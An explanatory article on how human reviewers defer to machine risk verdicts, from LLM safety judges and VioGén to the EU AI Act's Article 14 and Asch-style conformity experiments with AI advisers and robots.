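# Deference of Human Reviewers to Machine Risk Assessments in Safety Evaluation

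## Human reviewers and machine verdicts in safety evaluation

In safety evaluation, a person often reviews an item after a machine has judged it. For example, a chatbot answers a question about unblocking a drain, and an LLM judge, a large language model that grades or labels other models' outputs, labels the answer "safe, 97% confident". A human evaluator sees the answer and the label side by side and must confirm or overturn the label. The label is a machine verdict, meaning a machine's stated judgement of an item, shown to a person who has the final say. The evaluator is the reviewer, who accepts, changes or rejects the verdict.

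Several fields use the same arrangement. AI developers use LLM judges to label far more outputs than people could read, and ask people to check some of the labels. Social media companies run classifiers over posts and pass some of the posts to moderators. Public bodies use risk scores, as in Spain, where police officers who take a report of domestic violence fill in a questionnaire that covers matters such as weapons, money problems and whether the man was controlling. A system called VioGén turns the answers into a risk level, which officers may overrule. Women at higher levels get regular patrols or a place in a shelter, and women at lower levels get less protection. The system had more than 100,000 active cases in November 2024, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. In the United Kingdom, a Home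 Office tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) recommends enforcement steps against migrants, and a caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation. IPIC applies fixed rules and is not trained on data, so a machine verdict need not come from AI in the modern sense.

An organisation that already has the machine's label adds a human reviewer because it expects the person to make different mistakes. In an invented example, the judge labels 1,000 answers safe at a stated confidence of 97%. If that confidence is accurate, 30 of the answers are unsafe. A reviewer who misses one unsafe answer in five when working alone would catch 24 of the 30 and miss 6, provided that the reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's. This means that the unsafe answers the judge missed are no harder for the person than other unsafe answers. A reviewer who always follows the label would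 approve all 30.

Independence can fail because person and machine find the same items hard, or because the machine's verdict draws the person into its error. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports evidence of the second problem from the researchers' own experiment, in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations on the vital signs, or with both. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% on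 this scale means that participants lost their unaided ability to tell the two groups apart, and a larger fall means that they were more concerned about the wrong patients. Nurses without AI easily handled cases that the algorithm had trouble with, but the strengths of the two did not add up because participants failed to recognise reliably when a prediction was wrong.

### Deference and related terms

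A reviewer defers when seeing the machine verdict moves their answer towards it. An evaluator who would have called the drain answer unsafe, but confirms "safe" after seeing the label, has deferred. If they would have called it safe anyway, they have only agreed with the label. Deference can be sensible, since the label may be right and the evaluator's own impression wrong. Overreliance means following a verdict despite contrary evidence available to the reviewer. An evaluator overrelies on the label if they confirm "safe" when the answer on their screen ends by recommending a mixture that gives off poisonous gas.

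Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information, even when that information is correct. A moderator shows it by leaving threats online week after week because the classifier scored them as harmless, even though the victims' complaints are in the same file. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) defines the opposite error, algorithm aversion, as the tendency to trust an algorithm's opinion less than a human's even when the algorithm is demonstrably more accurate. An evaluator shows it by seeing an LLM judge make one silly mistake and from then on preferring the guesses of a less accurate colleague. Both tendencies can coexist in one team, and the team's average reliance on machine verdicts may then look appropriate even though hardly anyone weighs them well.

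Social psychologists, who have studied conformity since before Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, distinguish two reasons people conform, and both can lead an evaluator to change an answer to match a machine's. Under informational influence, people follow another's answer because they take it as evidence of what is true. For example, an evaluator who does not know whether two drain cleaners react with each other may accept the machine judge's answer because they think it is probably correct. Under normative influence, people follow another's answer to avoid the discomfort or consequences of disagreeing. An evaluator may confirm a label they think is wrong, for example, because a supervisor asks questions about every overturned label.

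Normative influence may affect reviewers even when the recommendation comes from a machine, because the software or the workplace can make it harder to disagree. Privacy International (2025), a campaign group, obtained redacted IPIC training manuals and based a complaint to the UK data protection regulator on them. Caseworkers can accept a recommendation without explanation, but to reject one they must pick a reason from a menu headed "why do you want to reject this case". For recommendations about preparing people for removal from the country, they have 5 days to reverse an acceptance and 20 days to reverse a rejection. Privacy International argues that this design pushes officials towards acceptance, given their backlogs. According to the manuals, however, the reasons help to find faults in the rules and the data. In a decision notice of November 2024, the regulator, the ICO, records the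 Home Office's position that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them.

Both accounts may be true. Reasons for rejections are useful to whoever maintains the rules, but having to give them makes rejection the slower choice. The manuals cannot show how much this changes caseworkers' decisions. Measuring that would take a comparison with a form that requires reasons for both choices or for neither.

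### Three routes to agreement

A review log typically records the answer, the machine's verdict, the reviewer's decision and the time. An entry marked "confirmed" can come about in three ways. The reviewer may have read the answer, judged it harmless and found that the verdict matched. The reviewer may have followed the machine because they know it has been right on nearly all answers of this sort. Or the reviewer may have pressed the button without looking at the answer or thinking about the machine's record.

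Deferring to a machine with a good record is a reasonable policy for an evaluator who wants to be right as often as possible. In the invented example, an evaluator who confirms all 1,000 labels is right 970 times. A careful reader who catches 24 of the 30 unsafe answers, but wrongly overturns 25 of the 970 safe ones, is right 969 times. The careful reader makes one fewer correct decision but stops 24 unsafe answers, while the other evaluator stops none. Which of them is the better reviewer depends on how much worse it is to pass an unsafe answer than to hold up a safe one, and in safety work it is usually much worse.

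An evaluator who confirms the machine judge's verdicts without checking its track record makes the same decisions as one who relies on that record, as long as the judge stays as good as it was. If the judge gets worse, perhaps after an update or on an unfamiliar kind of request, the evaluator who relies on the record has a reason to stop deferring once they learn of the errors, while the other will keep confirming verdicts.

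Little of this is visible in the log. A reviewer who catches 24 unsafe answers and raises no false alarms confirms 976 of 1,000 labels, while a colleague who reads nothing confirms all 1,000. Review times can help, since someone who confirms a label two seconds after a long answer appears can hardly have read it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine time stamps for signs of inattention, but warn that a single decision will rarely show that automation bias affected it. A short time also doesn't show whether the evaluator trusted the machine's good record or confirmed the label without any particular trust in it. A long time doesn't prove an independent check either, because an evaluator can read every line and still be influenced by the verdict. The nursing researchers report that their results did not come from lack of effort or from consciously handing over the decision,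 and that the predictions seemed to change how participants thought about the patients.

The Spanish figures show that an agreement rate alone reveals little about how carefully reviewers check a machine's assessment. Officials said that police accept VioGén's scores about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), another reprinted New York Times report. The number may be old, since reframe Tech, a German project on algorithms and the common good, takes the same percentage from a 2014 study. Officers could reach that rate by weighing each case with care and finding the score right 19 times in 20, or by looking beyond the score only when they noticed something glaring.

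VioGén's errors don't show which of these readings is correct either. About 8% of women whom the system rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the victims had a negligible or low score. These are grave failures of protection, but women at low risk can still be harmed, and the system places about 85% of women in the lower categories. If the scores carried no information, we would expect about 85% of the killings to fall in those categories, rather than 56%. This comparison is rough because the two percentages cover different years. To decide between the readings, we would need to know how the officers would have rated the same women without seeing the score, and an ordinary case file does not contain that.

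### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also supply them in a way that enables overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for people's possible tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

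The Act's wording is broader than the psychological definition given above, because "automatically relying" could describe an evaluator who follows a judge with an excellent record and has no contrary information to ignore. The duty, however, is narrow. As Laux and Ruschemeier point out, Article 14 requires providers to enable awareness of the bias but does not directly require anyone to reduce it. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and the legislative history does little to explain why.

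Laux and Ruschemeier object mainly to placing the duty on the provider. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but workload, training and accountability also affect how people rely on machines, and these lie with the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 obliges deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read a duty about automation bias into that. They also fear that providers will treat the awareness rule as a matter of printing a notice, and they argue against that reading because Article 14 requires effective oversight. However, overseers who hear constant warnings may start to discount correct outputs. Enforcement would also be hard, because showing that a decision was biased requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and people may reasonably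 disagree about that for judgements such as whether a selection of job candidates was fair.

Article 14 applies to only some of the reviews described here. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to decide on benefits, systems that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and systems that assess risks posed by migrants. A tool with VioGén's purpose would fall under the police heading if it met the Act's definition of AI. The list does not include content moderation or the labelling of AI outputs for safety, so this part of the law does not protect the evaluator with the drain answer.

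The duty also does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for the Annex III uses on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many existing systems may remain outside the Act for longer. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though a separate provision covers systems meant for public authorities.

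### The people in the experiments

To measure deference, researchers need to know how people would have answered without the machine, and the machine must be wrong often enough to show how people respond to its errors. Few hospitals or police forces would let anyone insert false verdicts into live cases, so researchers study people doing tasks where a mistake harms nobody. Many participants are university students, and many others are crowd workers, who do short paid tasks remotely through platforms such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific. A typical job might be to label forty chatbot answers for a few dollars.

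Such participants differ from safety reviewers in training and experience, but the most important difference may be in perceived stakes, meaning what the participant believes depends on the answer. Perceived stakes can differ from the stakes the task describes and from the money paid. For example, a student who reads that a wrong label could poison a family may know that the family does not exist. Even the nursing experiment, which used real patient records, took them from past cases, and nearly all of its participants were still in training.

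Experiments with students and crowd workers, who lose little by being wrong, may not show how safety reviewers behave, and it is unclear whether they overstate or understate deference. Participants with little at stake have little reason to read closely and may accept whatever answer the machine gives. But they also have no supervisor to placate and no form to fill in after disagreeing, so they may overturn a verdict that a caseworker with a backlog would let stand. A professional reviewer has more reason to care about a mistake, but may also have seen the machine be right many times in a row.

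## How experiments measure deference

Most experiments on deference to machines follow a design that Solomon Asch developed in the early 1950s using lines drawn on cards. The experimenter has other people give a wrong answer within a participant's hearing, then counts how often the participant repeats it. Psychologists call this design a conformity paradigm, and it works in much the same way when a machine gives the wrong answer.

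### Asch's line experiment

A student in Asch's experiment sat near the end of a row with six to eight others, who posed as fellow participants but worked for Asch. He showed the group a line beside three comparison lines and asked which of the three had the same length. Everyone answered aloud in turn, so the student heard almost all the others first. According to Futility Closet's *The Asch Conformity Experiments* (2021), Asch's confederates in a 1951 version answered the first two trials correctly and later gave a plainly wrong answer on 12 of the 18. Those 12 were critical trials, meaning trials on which the scripted answer is wrong or is one that people do not choose unaided.

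In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch reported that his 123 subjects erred on 36.8% of critical trials. Later experiments mostly found lower rates. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite a meta-analysis of 44 strict replications with an average error rate of 25%. Neither average describes a typical person. In Macmillan's textbook figure *Asch’s Conformity Experiment*, 76% of participants went along with the group at least once, so many must have given in on some trials and held out on others.

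An error rate measures conformity only if people rarely make the same mistake alone. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with 210 participants, five confederates and ten line tasks. The confederates answered four of the tasks correctly, and almost no participant erred on those. On the six critical trials, participants paid only a flat fee gave wrong answers 33% of the time on average, ranging from 10% to 47% across trials. The average was 25% in a group that earned an extra franc for each correct answer. The four correct trials are an imperfect baseline, though, because the lines were harder to tell apart in some tasks than in others. People judging the same lines alone would provide a better baseline.

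In 1955, Richard Crutchfield tested how seeing other people's answers affected the opinions participants gave anonymously. Participants who judged alone served as the baseline, and 19% of them agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Among those who first saw scripted answers in which others agreed, 58% did. The difference of 39 percentage points is a conformity effect, which is the share of people who choose the scripted answer after seeing it minus the share who choose it without seeing it.

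Franzen and Mader also tested political opinions, but compared two groups under opposite pressure. When the confederates supported more power for trade unions, 72% of participants also supported it, compared with 29% when the confederates opposed it. This 43-point gap combines the effects of pressure in both directions, so it is probably larger than the gap between either group and people who answer alone.

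These counts don't show why anyone conformed. Asch interviewed each subject straight after the session, before explaining the deception. In *Group Pressure and the Modification of Judgments* (1952), he called these interviews an indispensable source of evidence about differences between individuals. In most later experiments with machines, researchers collected only numbers and had to infer the reason from the design.

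### A machine in place of the group

Replacing Asch's group with a machine lowers the social pressure against dissent. A student who dissented in Asch's experiment contradicted half a dozen people to their faces, while an evaluator who overturns a machine's label usually does so alone, by clicking a button. However, the machine may have more informational influence than the group did. Asch's confederates had no better eyesight than the student, but a machine often comes with a claim about its accuracy, and researchers usually pair it with a task that people find hard. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that robots and avatars generally failed to produce normative conformity on Asch's line task unless they had strongly human features, such as a human-like appearance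 or gaze.

Machines are also easier to script than people. A program can show a thousand participants the same wrong verdict in the same words, and nobody has to train confederates. Some researchers instead use a real AI system and accept whatever errors it makes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and found that 15 used a real system and 7 a simulated one. A real system makes the task more realistic, but an accurate one gives researchers few errors to study.

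### Verdict-first and decide-first designs

In a verdict-first design, participants see the machine's verdict before giving any answer. Most safety reviewers work this way, as did participants in Michał Klichowski's experiments, who saw an AI's choice before making their own. The design yields only one answer per person and item, so the researcher needs a control group that judges the same items unaided. Suppose 100 evaluators see the drain-cleaner answer with a "safe" label and 60 of them call it safe, while 25 of another 100 call it safe without a label. The conformity effect is 35 percentage points. About 25 of the 60 would have said "safe" anyway, but nobody can tell which ones. The effect is also a net figure, so if 5 people said "unsafe" because the label annoyed them, it must have moved 40 others to "safe".

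In a decide-first design, the participant answers, sees the machine verdict, and may then revise. This lets researchers record every reversal for each person and item. Colin Holbrook and colleagues used this design to study simulated decisions about using force. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they examined used this order at least once, mainly because the usual measures require a first answer.

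Asking participants to answer before they see the machine's verdict makes them look at the item properly, which some would not have done with a verdict already on the screen. They may then stick to their answer out of pride or consistency. A second look can also change their minds, even without a verdict. To separate the effect of the second look from that of the verdict, a researcher would need a group that gets a second chance to answer but sees no verdict.

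*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) directly compared different timings of advice. Participants saw pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same man. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. The researchers recruited people living in Germany through Prolific, promised a bonus to the top 10% of performers, and told everyone that the AI could be wrong but not how often.

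In the first experiment, 80 participants received the advice at once on half of 160 pairs of faces and had to press a key to see it on the other half. They asked for it on 26.5% of those trials. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. People followed the advice more often when they had asked for it, but they probably asked when they were unsure, so this doesn't show that asking makes people deferential. A follow-up experiment offered a similarity score for each pair, and this did not improve accuracy either.

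Another experiment, with 86 participants, had three conditions of 40 pairs each: no advice, advice at once, and advice only if the participant's first answer contradicted the AI. In the last condition, participants changed their answer in 43.6% of the disagreements. The percentages that Kokje and colleagues report imply these rates of agreement with the AI:

| | First answer, before any advice | Advice shown at once | Final answer, advice shown only after disagreement |
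|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 89.4% | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| AI wrong | 25.6% | 28.3% | 37.6% |

If the first answers are taken as the unaided baseline, the conformity effect when the AI was wrong was about 3 points for people who saw its advice from the start and 12 points for people who saw it only after giving an answer that disagreed with it. If answering first protected people from the AI's mistakes, the effect should have been smaller in the second group.

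Kokje and colleagues nevertheless conclude that delayed advice reduces automation bias, partly because participants agreed with it less in the trials where it appeared. But delayed advice appeared only after a participant disagreed with the AI, so this comparison leaves out every pair on which they already agreed. Kokje and colleagues acknowledge that agreement over all trials was higher with delayed advice. Perhaps advice is harder to ignore when it appears only after a disagreement than when it is always on screen. The evidence on errors is thin, since the AI was wrong on just 3 of the 40 pairs in each condition, or 258 answers across all participants. Still, accuracy on those pairs was significantly worse with delayed advice, which is a reason not to assume that deciding first makes people more independent.

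### Switch rate, RAIR and RSR

The 43.6% figure is a switch rate, the share of disagreements after which the participant changes to the machine's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) compares it with a simpler measure, the agreement fraction, which is the share of all decisions that match the machine's. An evaluator who initially agrees with 95 out of 100 labels and adopts 1 of the other 5 has an agreement fraction of 96% and a switch rate of 20%. The switch rate measures deference more closely because it excludes cases where the evaluator already agreed with the machine.

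It does not reveal whether switching was wise. For that, researchers split the disagreements by who was right. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. The dermatologists then saw an AI's rating and could move their own. The researchers counted ratings of 1 to 40 as "benign" and 61 to 100 as "malignant", and treated anything in between as a wrong answer. In 1,953 cases, either the dermatologist or the AI was right at first, but not both:

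| First answer | AI verdict | Final answer | Cases in Küper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |

The dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in 139 + 82 = 221 cases, a switch rate of 11%. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person ends up right, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the machine's was right. Here it is 139 / (139 + 1,245), or 10.0%. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person stays right, out of those where their first answer was right and the machine's was wrong. Here it is 487 / (487 + 82), or 85.6%. Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced both measures in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions case by case.

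Neither RSR nor RAIR alone shows whether someone can tell good advice from bad. Someone who never changes an answer has an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of 0%, and someone who always gives way has the reverse, though neither is discerning. A discerning person switches more often when the machine is right than when it is wrong, so their RAIR is larger than 100% minus their RSR. The face-matching participants had a RAIR of about 59% and an RSR of about 84%, so they showed discernment, giving way to right advice in 59% of disagreements and to wrong advice in 16%. The dermatologists had almost the same RSR, but gave way to right advice in 10% of cases and to wrong advice in 14%. Their high RSR reflects a general reluctance to change their answers, and these counts give no sign that they could spot the AI's errors.

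Many researchers call every acceptance of a wrong verdict overreliance. This definition is broader than following a verdict against the evidence available to the reviewer, and it can greatly exaggerate the problem. The dermatologists ended up wrong along with the AI in 625 cases, but in 543 of these they had been wrong before they saw its rating. In the other 82, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the rating. Raees and Papangelis found that about half of the studies they reviewed used the broad definition, which counts both groups as overreliance.

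Like the agreement fraction, a single score for "appropriate reliance" doesn't show how often people catch an AI's errors, which is what an organisation wants a human check to do. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the share of decisions in which people rightly followed or rightly rejected an AI's advice rose by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points when the advice came with explanations. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the gain did not come from catching more errors.

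### Weight of advice

When answers are numbers, researchers can measure how much someone changes their answer as well as whether they change it. The weight of advice is the final estimate minus the initial estimate, divided by the advice minus the initial estimate. An evaluator who first rates the danger of an answer at 30 out of 100, sees a machine rating of 80 and settles on 45 has moved 15 points out of a possible 50, which gives a weight of 0.3. The weight is 0 if the evaluator ignores the machine and 1 if they copy it. It is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate and erratic when the two are close, because a change of two points can then produce a large weight. Küper and colleagues cut their values off at −1 and 1 for this or a similar reason.

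*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports that studies of advice-taking typically find a mean weight of about 0.3, meaning that people move on average 30% of the way towards the advice. It notes that different habits can produce this mean. One person may move 30% of the way every time, while another ignores the advice on 70% of the trials and copies it on the rest. In the paper's own experiment, 89 participants repeatedly estimated the mix of blue and orange dots on a screen, with advice from a machine. Most participants' answers fitted simple averaging best.

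The distinction between moving partway towards the machine's rating every time and copying it some of the time matters for safety review because ratings are often used to make yes-or-no decisions. Suppose an organisation blocks answers rated 50 or higher for danger, and an evaluator first rates an answer 90 while the machine rates it 10. An evaluator who moves 30% of the way ends at 66 and still blocks the answer. One who copies the machine's rating in 30% of such cases lets the answer through in those cases.

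The dermatologists gave the advice a mean weight of only about 0.1. The weight was slightly higher for right advice than for wrong advice, but they switched to wrong verdicts more often than to right ones. The results differ because the weight includes small changes in a rating, while the count of switched verdicts includes only changes that cross a cut-off. The same data can therefore support a mildly encouraging or a mildly discouraging account of their judgement, depending on the measure.

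### When following a wrong verdict is rational

All these measures take the correct answer as the standard, but participants don't know the correct answer. A fairer standard asks what someone should believe given what they do know. With two options, even prior odds and independent errors, Bayes' theorem supplies it. If h is the reviewer's accuracy and m is the accuracy that the reviewer believes the machine to have, then after a disagreement:

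probability that the machine is right = m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + (1 − m)h]

If a reviewer is right 70% of the time and believes the machine is right 90% of the time, they should expect that, out of 100 items, only the machine will be right on 27 and only the reviewer on 7. When the two disagree, the machine is therefore right with a probability of 27/34, or 0.79. A reviewer who switches to the machine's verdict at every disagreement gains 27 correct answers and loses 7. This policy is sound, even though an experimenter would score its RSR as zero because the reviewer follows the machine's wrong verdict on those 7 items. If the reviewer believes the machine is only 60% accurate, the probability falls to 0.39, and they should keep their own verdict. Under these assumptions, the reviewer should side with whichever of the two is more accurate.

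The formula should use the reviewer's accuracy on the item at hand, which can be far from their average. An evaluator who has read a recipe for poisonous gas at the bottom of the drain answer might be 99% sure that the answer is unsafe. If a machine that is right 90% of the time labels it safe, the formula gives only an 8% chance that the machine is right. Following the label here is overreliance by any standard. Asch's students also had an easy judgment to make, since anyone can compare three lines, but several witnesses with ordinary eyesight all gave the same conflicting answer. If the students believed that those reports were independent, they had evidence that something was wrong with their own view of the card.

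Two features of safety work shift the benchmark in opposite directions. First, unsafe items are often rare. Suppose only 5% of answers are unsafe, the reviewer with 70% accuracy says "unsafe" and the machine with 90% accuracy says "safe". The probability that the answer is unsafe is then about 1.3%. Second, some errors are worse than others. If passing an unsafe answer is 100 times as bad as holding up a safe one, the reviewer should hold the answer whenever that probability exceeds about 1%. So the reviewer can believe that the machine is almost certainly right and still have good reason to overrule it. Experiments that pay the same for every correct answer don't test whether reviewers overrule the machine for this reason.

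### Overstated accuracy

The benchmark depends on what participants believe about the machine, and experimenters often shape that belief with false information. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects to a well-known case. In 2022, Charu Rastogi and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to predict, with help from an AI, whether students would pass a class. They told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples that matched this figure. In the 36 test trials, they reversed eight of the AI's predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. When workers failed to reject the wrong predictions, the researchers attributed this to "anchoring bias", a tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees.

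Collins replies that the workers had every reason to believe the figure and that using credible information is not a bias, even when the information turns out to be false. The formula supports this argument. For someone who is right 70% of the time alone, a machine with 85% accuracy is right in 71% of disagreements, and one with 58% accuracy is right in 37%. The workers would have needed the 58% figure to know that they should resist, but the experimenters had told them 85%. On this view, when experimenters overstate a machine's accuracy, the compliance they measure is an effect of the deception rather than a bias.

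The objection is a good reason not to call this deference "bias", but the experiment still measures deference. Comparison with a control group shows how much the verdict changed people's answers, whatever they believed about the machine. Real evaluators can be in the same position as those workers, for example when a supplier exaggerates how good an LLM judge is, or when the judge has got worse since its last test. Knowing how many errors would get through in such cases is useful, even though the inaccurate claim about the judge would be at fault and not the evaluator.

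The best way to judge deference is to compare it with the accuracy participants were led to expect, and to include items on which even that accuracy would not justify following the machine. If 95% of people get an item right alone, a machine with a claimed accuracy of 85% is right in only 23% of disagreements about it. A participant with a typical view of the item who follows the machine is therefore making a mistake, even if the claim is true. Researchers can also vary the claimed accuracy while keeping the machine the same, as Kokje and colleagues did in an earlier face-matching experiment. Participants followed the AI more when told it was highly accurate, so they were at least using the information.

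Researchers can avoid the deception by telling participants the AI's true accuracy. Küper and colleagues told their dermatologists, correctly, that the AI was right about 80% of the time, and each dermatologist saw 5 wrong verdicts out of 24. But with a machine that is 99% accurate, an honest experiment would need 500 items to produce 5 wrong verdicts.

### Separating evidence from social pressure

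Zhong and colleagues used the Bayesian benchmark to study why people follow machines. In Study 1, they asked 60 Mechanical Turk workers to act as assistant physicians and diagnose 52 fictitious patients with either appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation of the lower bowel. For each patient, the workers saw one symptom and the diagnoses of one to three colleagues, labelled as human or AI clinicians. The researchers told them that every source, including the symptom, was 66.7% accurate and that the colleagues' information was independent. The workers chose a diagnosis and estimated the probability that it was correct. They earned £2, plus 2 pence for each correct diagnosis and 3 pence for each well-judged probability.

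Because all sources are equally accurate, a perfect reasoner would only count them. The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the patient has appendicitis, since independent pieces of evidence then simply add up. A source that is right two times in three doubles the odds of the disease it points to, so it adds or subtracts ln 2, or about 0.69. Zhong and colleagues fitted this model to the workers' stated probabilities:

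log-odds of appendicitis = bias + w(own) × own evidence + w(human) × human advice + w(AI) × AI advice

A weight of 1 means that people rely on a source exactly as much as its stated accuracy warrants. The estimated weights were 1.41 for the worker's own evidence, 1.00 for human advice and 0.87 for AI advice. Suppose the symptom points to one disease and a single AI clinician points to the other. The evidence is balanced, so the right answer is 50%, but a worker with these weights would give a 59% probability to the disease the symptom points to (leaving out a small general preference for appendicitis). If the clinician were human, the worker would say 57%. On average, these workers relied too much on their own evidence, and whether the advice came from a human or an AI changed the answer in this example by about two percentage points.

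Zhong and colleagues define informational influence as adjustment to how accurate a source is, and normative influence as any extra weight that one source gets over another of equal accuracy. Since the human and AI clinicians were equally accurate, they classify the extra weight given to the human clinicians as normative by this definition.

The definition assumes that the workers believed the instructions. If some of them suspected that an AI clinician was right less than 66.7% of the time, they would have discounted its advice as evidence, even if they had no wish for approval. It is also hard to see whose approval they could have wanted, since the colleagues were fictitious and nobody would learn what the worker had decided. Normative pressure from humans should also have given human advice more weight than its accuracy justified, but its weight was exactly 1.00, which is what accuracy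 alone justifies. The anomaly is that AI advice got less weight than that.

Zhong and colleagues concede that workers may have thought the human advice more accurate, and that people may see several AI clinicians as a single entity. Two diagnoses from copies of one program are worth little more than one, so anyone who saw the AI clinicians this way would be right to give the second less weight. Repetition could not matter when one human and one AI clinician disagreed, and in those scenarios workers followed their own symptom in 87% of cases if the human supported it and 81% if the AI did. This gap is about as large as in the scenarios with more advisers, which counts somewhat against the single-entity explanation, but the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Doubt about the AI's accuracy would explain the gap in both kinds of scenario. Asking workers how accurate they thought each clinician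 was would have helped to settle the matter.

In Study 2, another 50 workers judged 72 cases in which the sources' accuracy varied between 56% and 99%. Three advisers of one kind, human or AI, disagreed with one of the other kind, and a bar chart showed each source's accuracy. The weights fell to 0.72 for the worker's own evidence and 0.30 for both human and AI advice. At a weight of 0.30, people treat an adviser who is right 90% of the time like one who is right 66% of the time. Workers still took accuracy into account, siding with the majority in about 75% of cases when its members were more accurate than the lone dissenter and in about 32% when they were less accurate.

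In Study 2, the gap between the weight workers gave to human and AI advice disappeared. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figures drew attention away from who was giving the advice. A simpler explanation also fits: workers in Study 1 doubted the AI's accuracy, and a chart showing the accuracy in every case removed that doubt. Study 2 is a weak test of either explanation because workers gave so little weight to both kinds of advice. If they had again given AI advice about 14% less weight than human advice, the difference would have been only 0.04, which is less than the standard error of either estimate.

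## Laboratory experiments on conformity to machines

Asch's line task is a good test of whether machines exert social pressure because participants can see the right answer for themselves. Anyone who repeats a robot's wrong answer is therefore probably trying not to stand out.

### Robots in Asch's line task

Brandstetter, Racz and colleagues (2014), in *A peer pressure experiment*, repeated the line-judgment task with human actors as confederates for some participants and humanoid robots for others. Participants conformed to the humans but not to the robots. Beckner, Racz and colleagues (2016), in *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots*, from the same research group, describe choosing the lines by showing 107 sets to people working alone, then keeping the 15 that caused the most errors and 15 that caused hardly any. Four confederates answered before the participant, correctly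 on three warm-up trials and wrongly on all the others.

In another task, Beckner and colleagues gave each person in the row a different verb and asked for its past tense. The confederates always used the regular ending, as in "dived" rather than "dove". Because every verb was different, participants could copy only the habit of adding "-ed", not a particular word. They picked up the habit from people but not from robots, so hearing the pattern many times was not enough for participants to adopt it.

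In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) ran Asch's 18 trials with 60 adults. Twenty worked alone, twenty sat with three human confederates, and twenty sat with three 58 cm tall Nao robots. The human confederates made participants significantly less accurate on the critical trials, and 83% of the errors in that group matched the confederates' answer. The robots made no detectable difference, but with groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

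Children reacted differently. Vollmer and colleagues tested 43 pupils aged 7 to 9. The pupils made more errors on the critical trials with the robots than alone, and 74% of the errors they made with the robots matched the robots' answer. Random errors would match about half the time, since each trial had two wrong lines. No children sat with human confederates, so we can't tell whether robots influenced them as much as other children would have.

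### Why people follow robots on harder questions

In *Humans Conform to Robots*, Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) suspected that earlier robots had failed to make people conform because their answers were obviously false. They replaced the line-judging task with a card game that had no obvious answer. Thirty people, mostly students and local residents, each played 20 rounds with three snowman-shaped toy robots, 15 cm tall. In each round, a screen showed a word such as "irony", and the players picked whichever of six whimsical drawings fitted it best.

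The game used a decide-first design. Half the participants chose a card, saw how many players had picked each card, and then chose again. The other half also chose twice but did not see these counts, so their choices show how often people change their minds on a second look. In the six critical rounds, all three robots picked a plausible card that differed from the participant's.

Participants who saw the robots' picks switched to the robots' card in 28.9% of critical rounds (26 of 90), compared with 5.6% (5 of 90) in the control group. In one critical round, everyone initially chose the same card, a hand holding a tornado for the word "control", and nobody switched. Without that round, the switch rate among those who saw the picks was 35%, close to the 36.8% error rate that Asch reported.

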